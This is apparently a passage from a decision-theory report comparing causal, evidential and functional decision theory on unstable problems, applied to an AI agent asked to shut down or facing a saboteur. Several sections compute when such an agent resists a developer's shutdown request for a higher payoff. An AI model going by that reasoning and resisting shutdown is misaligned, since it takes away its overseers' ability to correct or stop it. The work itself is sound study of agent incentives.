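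Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses an average of 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). CDT has him buy one anyway, for the same reason that it always favours some plan under sabotage. His probabilities for the two boxes containing money add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more. By CDT's calculation that box is worth at least $1.50, and he buys it for $1. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

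In another version, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if he pays her 20 cents. A CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing, so the two offers form a Dutch book, which is a set of deals that guarantees a loss. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if it expected to use CDT on Tuesday.

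Oesterheld and Conitzer call the single sale "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. Spencer, who also rejects CDT, doesn't think that losing money over a series of choices proves irrationality. He discusses a variation on one of Ahmed's cases, in which an agent takes an opaque box, either alone or with $10. The box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and a $50 debt otherwise. She then bets on whether the prediction was right. If she thinks the two predictions equally likely, under CDT she takes both the box and the $10 and bets that the predictor was right, which loses $15 whatever happens. She could have made a sure $25 by taking the box alone and betting against the predictor.

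Spencer thinks both choices are rational. He compares the agent at the two stages to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, each doing what is best from her own point of view. A CDT agent in Two Rooms can't be defended this way, because if she thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, she values every option in Room 2 at more than $35 both before and after entering.

Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that an agent's preferences can change over time without irrationality. For example, a causalist stops wanting to commit to one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has already scanned her. No such event happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

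The buyer could avoid the sure loss by following on Tuesday the policy he would have committed to on Monday, but this doesn't help a buyer who faces only Tuesday's sale. It can also make trivial events matter. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have committed to at her first decision, she takes one box because she had a decision about a peppermint before the scan.

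A causalist could also deny that such a seller is possible. Neal leaves open whether an argument against another unstable problem would also show that the adversarial offer can't be realised. But the seller needs only a slight advantage over guessing. If she is right 55% of the time and puts between $2 and about $2.22 in the box she expects the buyer to leave, CDT will recommend buying a box and she will profit on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. They add that if the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly.

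### Risk aversion

Solomon suggests that people favour the envelope because they dislike risk. He includes the aversion to risk that some people seem to have even after allowing for the fact that a second $100,000 matters less to most people than the first. For example, many people prefer a sure prize of 1 to a lottery with an 89% chance of 1, a 10% chance of 2 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10% chance of 2 to an 11% chance of 1. No way of valuing the prizes makes both preferences maximise expected value.

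The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory permits this pattern. To value an act, the agent starts with the value of its worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In Solomon's example, the function squares the probability. Suppose an agent facing sabotage assigns probability 0.5 to a forecast of shutdown and 0.25 to a forecast of each plan. A plan yields at least 50 with probability 0.75 and yields 100 with probability 0.25, so it is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25. Shutdown is worth 40, so the agent shuts down, using only the unconditional probabilities that causalists accept.

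But once the agent is confident that it will shut down, it also expects both plans to be half intact, so an almost certain 50 from either plan looks better than 40 from shutting down. Solomon finds that deliberation ends in an equilibrium where all three acts are tied. If the predictor is 90% accurate and its errors split evenly, the agent is then about 85% confident that it will take the safe option. Solomon concludes that a risk-averse causalist is permitted to take the safe option and probably will, but isn't always required to.

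With the same weighting, the agent's probability of shutting down falls to 81% if the predictor is 95% accurate and to 77% if it is perfect, although one would expect a better saboteur to make the safe option more attractive. The same agent would also shut down if the predictor picked one of the three forecasts at random, even though each plan would then average 50. Risk aversion can justify shutting down in the sabotage case, but it leaves out the most obvious reason, which is that the predictor probably foresaw the plan.

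Solomon also says that a risk-averse causalist would enter Room 2 because she expects to take the envelope. This is true only if she is sure enough that she will take it. At the 85% equilibrium, she has about a 13% chance of getting nothing. If she squares probabilities, Room 2 is then worth only about 30 to her, so she takes the $35. A more risk-averse agent could be sure that she will shut down and then do so. But at r = 0.95, she would have to raise probabilities to about the ninth power, and would then prefer a sure 40 to a 90% chance of 100.

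Causalists who think this kind of risk aversion is irrational can dismiss the preference for the envelope as a common mistake. Their view gives the agent no reason to shut down, and Solomon admits that they can't use his answer to Two Rooms.

### Imprecise probabilities

If an agent's evidence is too vague to fix a single probability for each forecast, the agent can hold a set of probability assignments and judge each act by the assignment under which that act does worst. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this as a possible repair for CDT. Their buyer might consider one assignment on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. Each purchase then looks bad in its worst case, so he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more under every assignment. Borchert wants people who work on CDT and EDT to pay more attention to such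 rules. He mainly discusses a case from Spencer and Wells, but he thinks his discussion also applies to Oesterheld and Conitzer's cases.

This approach can justify shutting down when an agent faces sabotage. Suppose the agent rules out a shutdown forecast and thinks the probability of a plan A forecast could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Each plan is then worth 20 at worst, while shutting down is worth 40, so the agent shuts down. The proof that CDT refuses shutdown relied on the two plans' values adding up to at least 100 under any single probability assignment. Here the plans' worst cases come from different assignments, so they can add up to less.

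An agent that judges options by their worst cases may turn down two bets even if one wins exactly when the other loses. Some philosophers object that a rational agent should always accept one of two such bets. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite work arguing that agents with imprecise probabilities shouldn't follow that rule.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent has a reason to shut down only while it is unsure of its own choice. If it becomes certain that it will shut down, it should also think that an accurate predictor expected this. Once every assignment in its set puts the probability of a shutdown forecast above 0.8, each plan is worth more than 40 even in its worst case, and the agent no longer has a reason to shut down.

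### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Causalists often say that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrational people. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a bad result in one problem proves little, since any decision theory will do worse than a rival in a problem that rewards people for using the rival. But they point out that the buyer in their example loses money he could have kept by declining.

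The same answer applies to the sabotage case, where shutting down yields 40 whatever the forecast. Spencer and Wells make their point about equally rich rooms only for the Semi-Frustrater, but it also holds for the Frustrater, where the boxes and the envelope always contain $140 in total. If the predictor did reward irrationality, that would excuse carrying on and give the agent no reason to shut down. The reply is much stronger in the deployment case, where the developer does favour agents that would comply.

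### Both boxes and the envelope

Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated* (2024), combine Newcomb's problem with the Frustrater to show how hard it is to defend taking both boxes in the first and the envelope in the second. A simple example, which is not theirs, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an agent facing the Frustrater has the extra option of taking the envelope together with a visible $5. The envelope is empty if the predictor expected her to take both, and otherwise contains $40.

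| The agent's act | Prediction: box A | Prediction: box B | Prediction: envelope alone | Prediction: envelope and $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Box B | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Envelope alone | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Envelope and $5 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

Taking the $5 with the envelope pays $5 more than taking the envelope alone in every column, just as taking both of Newcomb's boxes always pays $1,000 more than taking one. So someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem would seem to have the same reason to take the $5. But if r is 0.95 and errors split evenly, people average about $39 when they take the envelope alone, $7 when they also take the $5, and about $3 when they take a box. If low averages are a reason not to take a box, they are also a reason not to take the $5.

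Spencer and Wells's rule doesn't resolve this. It requires an agent to take both of Newcomb's boxes because she can know that doing so yields the most, and would still know it after deciding. In the combined case, one of boxes A and B always yields more than the envelope, with or without the $5, but choosing a box is evidence that the other is better. No act meets the rule's condition, so the rule doesn't require her to take the $5. If someone removed boxes A and B, which she doesn't intend to open anyway, the rule would require her to take it.

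An agent that judges acts by their worst cases and rules out no forecast takes the $5 whether or not the boxes are there. When they are, that act guarantees at least $5, while every other act could leave the agent with nothing. The agent still takes two boxes from Newcomb's predictor and the envelope from the Frustrater, but in the combined case it averages 7 when it could have averaged 39. A causalist who wants to shut down under sabotage and still take Newcomb's extra $1,000 needs a reason for shutting down that isn't equally a reason to leave the $5.

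## Tossing a coin instead of shutting down

So far the agent facing sabotage has had to choose plan A, plan B or shutdown. Suppose it can also toss a fair coin to choose between the two plans. If the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land, the agent has an even chance of pursuing whichever plan survived, so the toss is worth 50, compared with 40 for shutting down. The case for shutdown therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee the result of the toss.

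### A predictor that knows only the odds

Suppose the predictor can work out how likely the agent is to choose each act, but not which one it will choose. It makes its forecast by drawing independently from the same probabilities. If the agent chooses between the plans with equal probability, it gets 100 half the time and nothing the other half.

Now suppose the agent shuts down with probability s and otherwise splits evenly. When it pursues plan A, the forecast was plan B with probability (1 − s)/2 and shutdown with probability s. Plan A is then worth:

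100 × (1 − s)/2 + 50 × s = 50

Plan B is worth the same, so the mixture is worth 50(1 − s) + 40s. Each percentage point added to s lowers that value by 0.1, so the agent does best by never shutting down.

The split between the plans has to be fairly even. An agent that pursues plan A with probability p and otherwise plan B can expect 200p(1 − p), which is 50 when p is one half but only 18 when p is 0.9. This exceeds 40 only if p is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A cleverer predictor would always spoil the likelier plan, in which case p must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, assumes that Death does this. If the man leans at all towards one city, Death waits there, so the even split is the best he can do.

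Randomising doesn't help in the deployment case. If the agent complies with probability c and the developer switches it on with the same probability, its policy has an expected value of c × (60c + 100(1 − c)), or 100c − 40c². This increases with c and reaches 60 at c = 1, so the best policy is to comply every time.

### A predictor that may foresee the toss

Suppose that with probability f the predictor foresees how the coin will land and spoils the plan it selects. Otherwise the predictor knows only that the coin is fair. The toss is worth 50(1 − f), which exceeds the 40 from shutdown only if f is below 0.2. At that threshold the predictor spoils the selected plan 60% of the time, so it needs to be only modestly better than guessing to make shutdown the better choice. Mixing the toss with some chance of shutdown gives a weighted average of 50(1 − f) and 40, which is never more than the larger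 of the two.

The threshold depends on what shutdown is worth. If it were worth only 10, the coin would be better for any f below 0.8. If it were worth 50 or more, the coin would never be better.

The value of the toss depends on how much the predictor can foresee, even though each plan may look worth 50 beforehand. If the predictor can foresee the coin, the toss selects the losing plan every time. Plommer illustrates this with a bet about pets. An animal shelter has tossed a coin to decide whether to send someone two cats or two dogs, named Tom and Tim. A friend offers the new owner a $100 bet on Tim's species, on the condition that the owner bets on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. Either bet would be fair by itself, but under this rule the owner always loses.

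Arbital's *Death in Damascus* shows how an agent can lose money this way. When the man chooses a city, he can also buy a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if he survives. A CDT agent that has settled on an even split between the cities thinks it has a 50% chance of survival, so it buys the ticket. If Death foresees which city the agent will go to, the agent dies and loses the $1.

### Punishing the toss

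A predictor can also penalise an agent for tossing a coin without knowing how it will land. According to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, in Newcomb's own version the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, mentions such penalties as one reason why randomising doesn't solve unstable problems in general. He adds that an agent can often ignore the device once it has given its result, which a predictor might also foresee.

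Suppose the saboteur foresees a decision to toss a coin with probability g, and spoils both plans when it does. The toss is then worth 50(1 − g), so the threshold is again 0.2. But the saboteur now has to predict only a decision, which it does well. If it foresees 95% of decisions to toss, the toss is worth 2.5, even if the coin is truly random. Even if the saboteur left the plans alone and only fined the agent 11 for each toss it foresaw, the toss would be worth 39.55 on average, slightly less than shutting down.

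Spoiling both plans can also give a causalist a reason to shut down, which she never had before. If c is her probability that the predictor expected a toss, the values of the two plans add up to 100(1 − c), so once c exceeds 0.6, neither plan can be worth 40. But this reason disappears as she becomes confident that she will shut down, because she stops believing that the predictor expected a toss, and the plans look better again.

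### Ahmed's merchant

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) uses a coin to argue against CDT. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* (2018) retells the case to answer the argument. A merchant in Damascus offers a man the result of a fair coin toss for a small fee. If the coin lands heads, the man will go to Aleppo, and if tails, he will stay. Death has predicted whether he will accept the offer, but the coin is indeterministic, so Death can't foresee how it will land. If the man chooses a city himself, Death has almost certainly foreseen which one.

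Suppose survival is worth 100 and the fee is 1. The toss is then worth 49, whatever the man believes about Death's location. If he thinks Death is in Damascus with probability q, then under CDT going to Aleppo is worth 100q and staying is worth 100(1 − q). These values add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. A CDT agent therefore never pays for the toss, however small the fee.

An EDT agent buys the toss because it expects 49 if it does and almost nothing if it doesn't. It would pay nearly 50. An FDT agent also buys it, because Death's location depends on what the agent's procedure outputs but not on how the coin lands. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed causalists would really refuse the toss.

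The proof that CDT rejects the coin is nearly the same as the proof that it rejects shutdown. If the merchant offered the toss to agents facing sabotage, EDT and FDT agents would pay up to 10 for it and shut down if it cost more, while a CDT agent would neither buy the toss nor shut down.

### Indecision as a free coin

Schwarz replied to Ahmed in a blog post, also called *Dicing with death*. A CDT agent ends its deliberation evenly undecided between the cities, at a deliberational equilibrium, and whatever then breaks the tie looks like chance to the agent. Harper writes that such a man will "have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Harper assumes that Death can't foresee the result of any chance device, including a coin or the man's own indecision. On that assumption, the man has no reason to pay a merchant for a coin, because his own indecision is just as unpredictable to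 Death.

Ahmed assumes instead that Death can foresee how indecision ends but not how the coin lands. Schwarz compares this with the other possibilities. His scores, with survival at 100, are:

| What Death can foresee | CDT agent's average | EDT agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the toss nor how indecision ends | 50 | 50 minus the fee |
| The toss only | 50 | 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the toss | 0 | 50 minus the fee |
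| Both | 0 | 0 |

With the coin available, the EDT agent does worse than the CDT agent in the first two rows and better in only one. But it does worse only because Schwarz doesn't let it choose to remain undecided. If it could, it would value indecision at 50 in those two rows and do as well as the CDT agent.

Schwarz also doubts that CDT recommends indecision when Death can foresee how it ends, since indecision then means certain death. Even with the coin available, no choice or state of indecision is stable. For example, an agent certain that it will buy the toss has no idea where Death is, so it would rather go straight to Aleppo and save the fee.

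Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. He imagines that tossing the coin means losing both arms. An agent who is confident of tossing it should notice that going straight to Aleppo offers a fair chance of survival with both arms. Schwarz suspects people favour the coin because they see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be. He still thinks one can rank the unstable states by how well the agent can expect to do in each, and deciding to toss the coin then ranks highest. This brings him close to Ahmed's verdict about what to do, although he reaches it by adding to CDT.

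Schwarz returned to the subject in *Decision problems without equilibria*, where he argues that treating indecision as just a set of beliefs about one's own choice doesn't avoid the difficulty. In his example, Death foresees only 60% of choices, but his sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what they will do. The man should surely pick a city, although neither choice is stable. Gallow objected in the comments that CDT contradicts itself if indecision is one of the options. The theory would reject indecision because it leads to certain death, and then recommend an even split between the cities, which seems to be the same as indecision. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't an option, but insisted that a theory recommending it must take its harmful effects into account.

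When no option is stable, Schwarz notes, one could say that every act is forbidden, that decision theory has no advice to give, or that it is indeterminate which acts are permitted. He also tentatively suggests a rule under which the agent looks for groups of options that still seem at least as good as the alternatives once it expects to choose from them, takes the best such group and ignores everything outside it. Under sabotage, that group consists of the two plans, because an agent that expects to pursue one of them, without knowing which, values each at 50 and shutdown at 40. The rule would resolve the instability by excluding shutdown, the safe option.

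Plommer concludes that stability can't be a requirement of rationality, since an agent can't be obliged to make a stable choice when none exists. He accepts most of Joyce's account, but thinks Joyce is wrong to let the man choose a random mixture of the cities, because CDT ranks a mixture below either city if Death can foresee its result.

### Can Death foresee one chance device and not another?

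In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Lu accepts Ahmed's proof that a CDT agent never pays for the coin toss. But Lu argues that the case may not make sense, because it is hard to see how Death could know how the man's deliberation will end if the man himself can't.

Lu considers two ways Death might predict the man's choice. The first is to fit a statistical model to the man's past behaviour. But meeting Death is a new kind of event, so even a man who has gone to Aleppo every Monday of his life may behave differently after it. The second is to simulate the man's reasoning. Lu replies that the simulation would reach the same even split and could go no further, because whatever breaks the tie looks random from the man's point of view.

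The second reply is too quick, because something can look random to the man and still be predictable to Death. If a quirk of his nervous system breaks the tie, a simulation that includes the quirk will break it the same way. Soares and Levinstein describe such a "pseudo-random" coin, which has no pattern the agent can detect but whose result Death can foresee.

Even if the case makes sense, Lu thinks the man should keep his money. Lu compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In one version, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements, so using the gadget at the last moment deprives him of information, and CDT recommends it. In the other, the goalkeeper chooses a side as soon as the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget does nothing in this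 version except leave a scar, and that people who favour the coin are confusing Ahmed's case with the first kind of penalty.

The comparison explains why the coin is attractive, but people who fully understand the second penalty can still use the gadget. Those who use it will score half the time, while those who don't will score about once in a hundred attempts. Lu concedes that causalists would do badly in Ahmed's case but says that they merely face bad options. Yet everyone who meets Death has the same options, one safe city and one fatal one.

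### With a coin and without one

None of the three theories recommends shutting down when the agent facing sabotage can toss a coin without lowering its payoff, and the predictor can't foresee the result and doesn't punish the toss. EDT and FDT agents toss the coin because they value the toss at 50 and shutting down at 40. CDT also values the toss at 50, but never ranks it above the better-looking plan. A CDT agent may toss the coin if it thinks the predictor was equally likely to have spoiled either plan. Otherwise, it pursues the plan it thinks is less likely to have been spoiled.

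A deterministic program has no such coin. It can use a starting value, called a seed, to compute numbers that look random, but a predictor with the program and the seed can compute the same numbers. If the program assigns a 10% chance to the predictor having the seed, a toss is worth 45 and it should still toss. At 25%, a toss is worth 37.5, and EDT and FDT agents shut down. A predictor that ran a copy of the program with a separate source of randomness would learn only the odds of each choice.

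If the predictor is certain to have the seed, f is 1 and the toss is worth nothing. An EDT agent then shuts down and gets 40, as does an FDT agent if the predictor modelled its program. A CDT agent still won't shut down. According to Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, the usual remedy for its endless changes of mind is an extra rule that makes it adopt the even split. A deterministic program can follow that rule only by using pseudo-random numbers or some other fixed way of breaking the tie. The predictor can work out the result in advance, so the program pursues the plan the predictor has spoiled and gets nothing.

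## Can the agent infer that its choice has already been simulated?

An FDT agent complies with a shutdown request because it treats the developer's forecast as depending on its own output. A CDT agent could comply because its choice might cause the forecast. If the developer made the forecast by simulating the agent, the agent may be that simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, credit this idea to several writers, including Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They apply it to Newcomb's problem, with an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is simulated, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. On average, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both, so CDT recommends it.

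### From a reliable forecast to a simulation

A predictor can be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices without simulating anyone. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking one box once the predictor's accuracy, r, exceeds 0.5005. Neal argues that a predictor could do well enough with present technology by examining people, looking up details such as their age and grades, and using statistical patterns. A participant who knows that her choice was predicted this way has no reason to think she is the predictor's simulation.

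A predictor can also rely on an abstract argument. If a developer knows that an agent follows CDT and doesn't suspect a simulation, the developer can forecast its response to a shutdown request by comparing 60 with 100. Under sabotage, a few lines of algebra prove that a CDT agent never shuts down, which rules out one of the three forecasts. The saboteur would still need something else, such as a correlate or a model of how the agent breaks ties, to predict whether it will choose plan A or plan B.

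Near-perfect accuracy is harder to achieve in these ways. A person could let her choice depend on whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so a predictor that almost never errs seems to need a model of her that includes the friend. Neal concludes that only a predictor that simulates participants' thoughts could be nearly perfect, and adds that such a predictor may be beyond any possible technology.

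That argument concerns people, who might decide in any number of ways. If an agent always picks the larger of two known payoffs, anyone who can compare the payoffs can predict it perfectly without simulating it. A perfect record is therefore good evidence of simulation only if it comes from predicting agents whose choices depend on many details of their thinking.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if nobody literally simulated the agent, because what an agent identifies with might depend only on how the thing behaves. This makes the inference easy, but the argument applies very broadly. For example, a developer's written comparison of 60 with 100 gives the same answer as an agent that resists, so such an agent would have to consider whether it is that written comparison.

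### Which agent am I?

Suppose the agent knows that the predictor ran n exact simulations of it, that the real agent runs too, and that it cannot observe which one it is. Under the main rules for self-locating belief, it then divides its credence equally among the n + 1 instances. Its credence q that it is simulated is n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one simulation and about 0.91 for ten.

The rules give different answers when the number of agents is uncertain. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget any earlier awakening. Halfers say that on waking she should still give heads a probability of one half, because she always knew she would wake at least once. Thirders say one third, because if the experiment ran many times, a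 third of the awakenings would follow heads. Generalised thirding, or the self-indication assumption, gives each situation a credence in proportion to the expected number of agents in it.

Cooper and colleagues apply both rules to a Newcomb predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random if the coin lands heads, and simulates the agent if it lands tails. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is one third, and a halfer's is one quarter. CDT recommends taking one box under either rule, because it does so whenever this credence exceeds about 0.001.

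In game theory, "absentmindedness" means that an agent can be in the same state of information more than once in a single course of events. An agent that can't tell its real self from its simulated self is in this situation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), which studies players who simulate their own game together before playing it, finds that most counting rules give the same probabilities when there is no absentmindedness. According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), CDT and EDT also have the same equilibria in that case.

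### What an offer reveals, and what still running reveals

An agent might also try to infer the forecast from the fact that it faces a choice at all. In an example from an online forum, a reliable predictor offers a person $1 and explains that it makes this offer only to people it expects to refuse. If she believes the explanation, she can infer that the predictor expected her to refuse. Some contributors argued that a person who takes the dollar shows that she doesn't exist, because nobody who would take it should have received the offer. Others answered that she would gain a dollar and show only that the predictor was wrong.

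The second answer is better if the predictor can err. If the predictor is right with probability r, a person disposed to take the dollar is offered it with probability 1 − r, so she earns 1 − r dollars on average. A person disposed to refuse earns nothing. If the predictor is perfect, both earn nothing. The deployment case is similar in that the developer gives the chance to resist only to agents it expects not to resist, but an agent that doesn't resist still gets 60.

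The person can't infer the forecast from the offer if she may be a simulation, because a predictor that simulates people has to show the simulated person the offer before it can make a forecast. The contributor who proposed the example concluded that she shouldn't treat her own existence as evidence, and should think of her decision as settling what she does if she is ever in this situation.

In both shutdown cases, the agent also can't conclude from the fact that it is still running that it wasn't expected to shut down. A saboteur that expects the agent to shut down leaves each plan half intact and doesn't touch the agent, so the agent is still there to choose whatever the forecast was. In the deployment case, a real agent is running because the developer expected it to shut down when asked. The inference would be sound if a developer switched on only agents that it expected to carry on,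 perhaps because an interruption would ruin the work, but it would still fail for a simulated agent.

### The shutdown request may be part of the simulation

The same exception matters in the deployment case, where EDT and CDT agents resist because they infer from the request that the developer predicted compliance. A simulated agent receives the request before the developer has made a prediction. The calculations below for the two shutdown cases use the payoff tables but are original to this report, not taken from Neal or from Cooper and colleagues. Suppose the developer ran one perfect simulation and a simulated agent cares about what the real agent gets. A CDT agent holds its counterpart's act fixed while comparing its own options.

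Suppose the agent expects its counterpart to comply. If the agent is real, complying yields 60 and resisting yields 100. If it is simulated and complies, the developer switches on the real agent, which complies and gets 60. If it is simulated and resists, the real agent never runs, so the payoff is 0. Complying is therefore worth 60 and resisting is worth 100(1 − q), where q is the probability that the agent is simulated. The agent complies if q exceeds 0.4. With one simulation, q is 0.5 and resisting is worth 50, so the agent complies.

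An agent that expects its counterpart to resist will decide to comply instead. If the simulated agent resists, no real agent hears the request, so an agent that hears it must be the simulation. Complying would then cause the developer to switch on the real agent, which would resist and get 100, while resisting would yield nothing. Complying is therefore the only choice that CDT still recommends once the agent expects to make it.

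An EDT agent also complies. It assumes that its counterpart will do whatever it does, so resisting would show that it is the simulation and that the real agent will never run. It therefore expects 60 from complying and 0 from resisting. Even given the request, its choice is now evidence about the forecast.

The counting rules start to matter if the developer is less reliable. Suppose it simulates the agent 60% of the time and otherwise forecasts by tossing a coin, which makes r 0.8. In 100 such cases with an agent disposed to comply, there are 60 simulated agents, and the developer switches on 80 real ones. A thirder's credence in being simulated is 60/140, or about 0.43. A halfer starts with the 80 cases in which anybody hears a request. Two agents hear it in 60 of them, so she puts the probability of being simulated at half of 60/80, or 0.375. The threshold for complying is 0.4. The thirder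 therefore complies, expecting 60 from complying and about 57 from resisting, while the halfer expects 62.5 from resisting and prefers to resist. The best policy chosen in advance is to comply every time, which averages 48.

Work on self-locating belief shows the same pattern. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, reports philosopher Rachael Briggs's observation that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for a halfer only if she also follows CDT. A halfer who follows EDT expects to make the same bet at every awakening and counts all of those bets. EDT instead has trouble with thirding. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses the objection that an EDT agent using generalised thirding counts its copies twice, once when judging where it probably is and again when adding up the effects of all their actions. *The Computational Complexity of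 Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) accordingly studies CDT with generalised thirding and EDT with a version of halfing.

### Simulation doesn't make a causalist shut down under sabotage

The argument does not support shutdown in the sabotage case. Suppose the agent expects its counterpart to shut down. If the agent is the simulation, pursuing a plan makes the predictor spoil that plan, but the real agent shuts down and gets 40. If the agent is real, the predictor expected shutdown and left both plans half intact, so pursuing either one yields 50. If q is the probability that the agent is the simulation, pursuing a plan is worth 40q + 50(1 − q), which exceeds the 40 from shutting down at every q below 1.

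| The agent's act | Value if simulated | Value if real | Value at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment: comply | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Deployment: resist | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Sabotage: shut down | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sabotage: pursue a plan | 40 | 50 | 45 |

The table assumes that the counterpart complies or shuts down, but the conclusion about sabotage holds without that assumption. Whatever the agent expects its counterpart to do, the average value of the two plans equals the value of shutting down if the agent is the simulation, and exceeds it by 10 if the agent is real. At least one plan therefore beats shutting down by 10(1 − q) or more.

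If the simulation and the real agent can toss separate coins, pursuing a plan is also the best policy to choose in advance. A deterministic agent's best policy is to shut down, which CDT never recommends.

Cooper and colleagues describe a close parallel, adapted from Oesterheld and Conitzer's example of a seller who offers boxes to a predictable buyer. In the adapted version, the seller predicts the buyer's choice by simulating him. If the simulation buys neither of the two $1 boxes, she puts $3 in one of them at random. If the buyer and his simulation can't randomise independently, his best policy is to buy nothing. But suppose he expects his counterpart to buy nothing. If he is the real buyer, each box has a one-half chance of holding $3, so he expects to gain 50 cents by buying one. If he is the simulation, he is indifferent. He therefore buys a box and loses his dollar. Cooper and colleagues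 also show that, when he can't randomise, no initial beliefs about his own choice would lead CDT to recommend buying nothing.

### How far CDT can match the best policy

These two cases raise the general question of whether a suitable view about where one might be can bring CDT into line with the best policy. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest expected payoff given that the agent has it, which is an evidentialist standard. If a predictor relied on the agent's genes, a causalist who could bind herself to a choice at any time after birth would still want to take both of Newcomb's boxes.

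They build on a 1997 result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, which covers problems where everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. In these problems, a CDT agent that uses generalised thirding and expects to follow the best policy has no reason to depart from it. But things can depend on an agent's policy without being copies of the agent, and the result does not cover those cases.

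Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora defects. Theodora chooses twice, forgetting her first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with exactly this probability if she simulated Dorothea three times, then did what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if Theodora ran six simulations of her, three for each choice, which makes her credence in being simulated 6/7.

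Not every kind of dependence fits a fixed number of simulations, so Cooper and colleagues offer several models.

| How the agent models what depends on its policy | Mathematical condition on the dependence | What follows for CDT |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of simulations | A polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, with no negative coefficients | It permits the best policy |
| More and more simulations, as an approximation | Continuous | Policies it permits in the approximations approach the best ones |
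| A number of simulations that varies with the policy | Differentiable | It permits the best policy |
| Weights for how strongly each thing responds to the policy, with no simulations | Differentiable | It permits the best policy |

In the last model, called "generalised generalised thirding", the agent gives more credence to being something whose behaviour responds strongly to the agent's policy. These credences match those from a simulation model whenever one exists.

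CDT can permit bad policies as well as the best one. Except in the approximations, it permits a policy exactly when no slight shift towards any act would raise the policy's expected payoff. It therefore permits Dorothea to cooperate with probability 0.88, her best policy, and with probability 0.36, her worst. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) similarly finds that a forgetful agent's equilibria can be arbitrarily worse than its best strategy, because the agent may need to change two choices together and gains nothing by changing either alone. This problem doesn't arise in the deployment case with a perfect simulation, where the expected payoff keeps rising with the probability of complying, so CDT permits only the policy of always complying.

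The results also rest on two assumptions that matter for sabotage. The first is that copies randomise independently, which deterministic agents can't do. The second is that the dependence on the agent's policy is continuous. This excludes a saboteur that always spoils whichever plan the agent is more likely to choose, because its behaviour changes abruptly when the agent's probabilities cross 50%. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some discontinuous problems, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT permit the best policy. They count a theory as reasonable if it gives some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that the policy rules out.

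Neal also concludes in his later paper that, under CDT, a participant should take one box when the predictor simulates participants almost perfectly. He shows that a participant may do best to choose at random if the simulations are less reliable and the predictor runs several.

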